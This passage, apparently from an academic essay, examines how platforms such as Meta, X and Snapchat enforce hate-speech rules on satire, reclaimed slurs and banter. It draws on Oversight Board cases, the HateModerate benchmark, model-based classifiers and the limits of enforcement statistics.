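Karg's site *Would it stay up?* offers a way to compare such changes. It has 29 versions of nine platforms' rules from 2022 to 2026. After a platform's first version, the site includes a new one only if it changes what the platform prohibits or allows, so the 29 versions cover 20 changes. The user picks a statement, and an AI model called CoPE applies each version to it. Because the statement stays the same, a different verdict should be due to the rule. Ross and colleagues used the same design with human annotators.

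Karg warns that the verdicts come from one model applying the rules and don't show what platforms remove. The model also makes mistakes, especially with short, broad rules. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. CoPE classified statements criticising immigration policy and a religion's teaching as violations of this rule, with up to 79% confidence, although Karg had written them as examples that should stay up. Röttger and colleagues found that a one-sentence definition didn't help people agree, and it apparently doesn't help a model much either.

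When a rule has several possible outcomes, such as removal, reduced reach or a label, Karg asks the model about each one separately, because asking about two at once shifted its answers. Users can also enter their own text. They could try message B, but they would learn little about how X should treat it, because the model wouldn't know whether the recipient minded.

### Satire and reclaimed slurs at the Oversight Board

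The Board's cases show how moderators apply Meta's exceptions. The best-known case on satire, decided in May 2021, concerned the "two buttons" meme, a cartoon of someone sweating over which of two buttons to press. A Facebook user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button carried the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the post and eventually settled on its hate speech policy as the reason.

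The Board overturned the decision. Most members thought the meme mocked the Turkish government for holding two contradictory positions, and that the user was therefore repeating the hateful claims to criticise them. A minority thought this purpose wasn't clear enough. The members disagreed about intent even though they had far more time and context than a moderator gets.

At the time, Facebook had an exception for satire but hadn't published it. The Board asked the company to publish it, and the exception is now in the public policy. The Board also recommended letting users explain in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. Meta introduced a general box for adding context to appeals on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, according to *Adding context to user appeals*. Moderators can read there what the speaker claims to have meant, but only after the post has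 been removed, and someone who posted a sincere insult can still call it satire.

The Arabic reclaimed-words case, decided in 2022, began when an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption explained that the user wanted to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it after another review. The Oversight Board found that the post fell under two exceptions, one for self-referential or empowering use and one for quoting hate speech. The Board had chosen the case because it considers wrongly removing persecuted minorities' posts a serious and widespread threat to their freedom of expression.

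A bystander's report was enough to restart the process, and the post was removed a second time, even though a moderator had already accepted it and neither the post nor the exception had changed.

Four years later, the same exception was still causing mistakes. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that the company had removed for containing slurs:

- a Greek podcast clip in which a drag queen uses a slur for gay men about themselves;
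- a video from Berlin in which a Turkish-speaking gay man does the same in Turkish;
- a Spanish comment about an Ecuadorian singer's band, with a word once used to demean Indigenous and mixed-race people and since reclaimed;
- a rap battle in which a Black rapper uses the n-word and a white rapper answers with a derogatory word for white people;
- an Indian video about a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary that repeats a caste slur as an acknowledgment of resistance.

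Meta restored all five after the Board drew its attention to them. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), from two months earlier, describes a Brazilian post about older women's love stories that was removed and then restored in the same way.

In these six cases the written rule was adequate, but the people or software applying it got it wrong. The cases can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is, because they reached the Oversight Board only after users appealed and the Board selected them. The Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) explains that such summary decisions concern errors Meta has already reversed and set no precedent.

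The rap battle differs from the other cases. Meta says the white rapper used the word self-referentially, which is true, but the two men were also trading insults in a performance both had agreed to. A rule for consenting performers, like YouTube's rule for roasts, would explain the result at least as well.

Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) describes a Kenyan case from December 2025 in which the company removed a political comment because it contained a word on its list of slurs. Meta translated the word as an insult to the intelligence of the Kikuyu, an ethnic group. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. Experts and public commenters had pointed out that the word's ethnic overtones aren't fixed and that it has several colloquial meanings. The Board wants Meta to consult people in a country when it adds words to the list and when it audits the list.

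Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently" create exclusion and intimidation, but somebody has to decide which words do, and the answer can vary within a country. Any rule based on conventional meaning has this practical problem. Cercas Curry and colleagues would presumably agree with the Board that dataset makers and platforms need people who know the culture.

The Oversight Board takes bystanders into account. In one decision, it accepted that slurs can intimidate or upset users and discourage them from speaking, particularly when nothing in the post signals that the speaker means no offence. It wants Meta to allow a reclaimed slur when the post has clear contextual clues, a position close to Bianchi's account of reclaimed slurs. A post without such clues could still be removed, even if the speaker's friends understand it.

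### Do detectors follow the written rule?

Software finds many of the posts that platforms act on, so it matters whether the software follows the platform's policy. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such software follows the 41 rules in Facebook's hate speech policy as of November 2022.

1. Graduate students searched existing datasets for hateful texts that broke each rule. Where they found too few, they wrote some or had GPT-3 generate them.
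2. Sixteen other students checked the matches. A text stayed in only if everyone who checked it agreed that it broke the rule.
3. The researchers then looked for harmless texts that closely resembled the hateful ones, again filling gaps with generated or handwritten examples.
4. Four more students checked that the harmless texts were relevant to the rule.

The result was 4,796 hateful and 2,908 non-hateful examples. The students who checked them agreed about 90% of the time on both kinds, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.52 for the hateful texts, compared with 0.81 for the non-hateful ones. Even with the rule in front of them, the students didn't find it easy to say which hateful text broke which rule.

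Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, along with two versions of the language model RoBERTa, one from Facebook and one from the research group Cardiff NLP. All four followed the rules on severe content, such as violence, better than those on milder content, such as stereotyping. OpenAI's tool followed the policy most closely, while the other three often flagged harmless texts. When the researchers added their examples to one popular detector's training data, the detector did much better on HateModerate and HateCheck, and about as well as before on its original test.

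The weakness with stereotypes suggests that a detector could misjudge message A, but HateModerate is less informative about the other messages. Its harmless texts fall into four classes: support for a group, criticism of hate, neutral statements, and offensive remarks about groups that the policy doesn't protect. None of these is for satire, reclaimed slurs or banter. A detector could therefore pass every test in HateModerate and still remove all five posts from the June 2026 cases.

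About two thirds of the examples came from DynaHate, whose codebook excludes men, white people and heterosexuals from its scope. Facebook's policy protects people on the basis of sex, race and sexual orientation without excluding those groups, so some texts labelled harmless in DynaHate might break Facebook's rules. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 and a human annotator to look for such errors, and removed the roughly 3.6% of texts labelled harmless that turned out to be hateful.

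Meta has also changed its policy since 2022. One of the 41 rules banned expressions of hate towards a group, such as "I despise". Meta's current list doesn't contain that rule, although the policy's introduction still says that the company removes expressions of contempt. A detector trained on HateModerate would keep applying the 2022 list until someone relabelled the examples.

### Moderation by language models

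A language model given the policy in its prompt avoids that delay, at least in principle, because it can apply a new version of the text to the next post. In 2026 the Oversight Board consulted the public on the use of language models in moderation. The use of automation in general is no longer in doubt. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms should use the automated systems they were adopting during the pandemic only temporarily. A follow-up by York and McSherry (2026) is titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

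X's California report describes an older kind of system. Its abuse detector learns from violations X has already detected, so past enforcement supplies the gold labels. Human reviewers check some of the posts it flags, and X acts on others automatically, depending on how accurate it expects the model to be. If moderators wrongly removed reclaimed slurs and the speakers didn't appeal, those removals can become training examples, and the next model will learn the mistake. Hateful posts that were wrongly left up can teach it the opposite mistake. In a case about emojis, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave two posts up and asked the company to audit the training data for its automated hate systems.

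CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, commented on the Board's consultation in October 2026. Its comment, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, focuses mainly on hate that models miss. CyberWell argues that humour, disclaimers and coded language can make harmful posts look benign. One of its examples is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice-box emoji in place of the word "Jews". A model that excuses posts with a joking tone would let such a video through, but one that treats all jokes as suspect would remove the "two buttons" meme.

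*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models turn one written moderation rule into a vast number of very small ones. This matters when a rule uses a word like "empowering", which human moderators also have to interpret. But a model's interpretation applies at once to everything it processes, and nobody has written that interpretation down.

Context is the harder problem, and a better model solves only part of it. The exceptions for reclaimed slurs and speech between friends depend on facts such as who is speaking, what came before and whether the recipient minds. A platform could include the thread and follower records in the prompt, and results from Menini and colleagues and from Radfar and colleagues suggest this would help. But it would have to ask the recipient for their opinion. If X automatically removes an insult that its policy says may need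 a report from the recipient, the recipient never gets the chance to say it was welcome.

Because hateful posts are rare, even a model with a low error rate can flag more harmless posts than hateful ones. Suppose a model reads a million posts, of which 0.29% are hateful, the average that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter. If it catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 2,610 hateful posts and 9,971 harmless ones, so about four in five flagged posts are harmless. These error rates are invented, but a platform with similar ones would do better to have people review the flagged posts than to remove them automatically. Harmless posts containing slurs or insults would probably account for a large share of the mistakes.

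Platforms don't have to remove every flagged post. X may remove severe, repeated slurs but only limit the visibility of isolated ones. Limiting a post by mistake does less harm than removing it, and X labels the posts it limits and lets their authors appeal. But a drag queen whose posts no longer appear in search results still loses part of an audience.

### What enforcement records leave out

Platforms publish counts of the content they remove. In the last three months of 2020, for example, YouTube removed more than 97,000 videos and 46 million comments for hate speech. These totals don't show how many of the removed comments were jokes between friends or reclaimed slurs, or how many hateful comments stayed up.

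Posts that nobody reported are mostly missing from the records unless software flagged them. The wheelchair user who is quietly insulted by message D probably won't report it, and no classifier is likely to pick it out. The same goes for hostility that only insiders recognise. A platform that counted reports would conclude that such posts are harmless, but the people they hurt may not have reported them because they expected nothing to come of it.

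Appeals are an equally poor measure of wrongful removals. A user whose one-word greeting to a friend was removed has little reason to appeal, so the error rate among appealed posts isn't a reliable estimate of the rate among all removed posts.

Self-censorship is even harder to detect. After having one or two posts removed, a gay user may stop using a reclaimed slur, misspell it to get past the filter, or move the conversation elsewhere. If many people do this, wrongful removals fall and the platform's figures improve, just as they would if moderators had become better at recognising reclaimed slurs.

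To tell these explanations apart, a platform would need to take a random sample of all posts, including those it removed, and ask the speakers and recipients about them. It would also need to survey users about what they had decided not to post. Their answers would depend on memory, but logs of removed posts don't contain that information.
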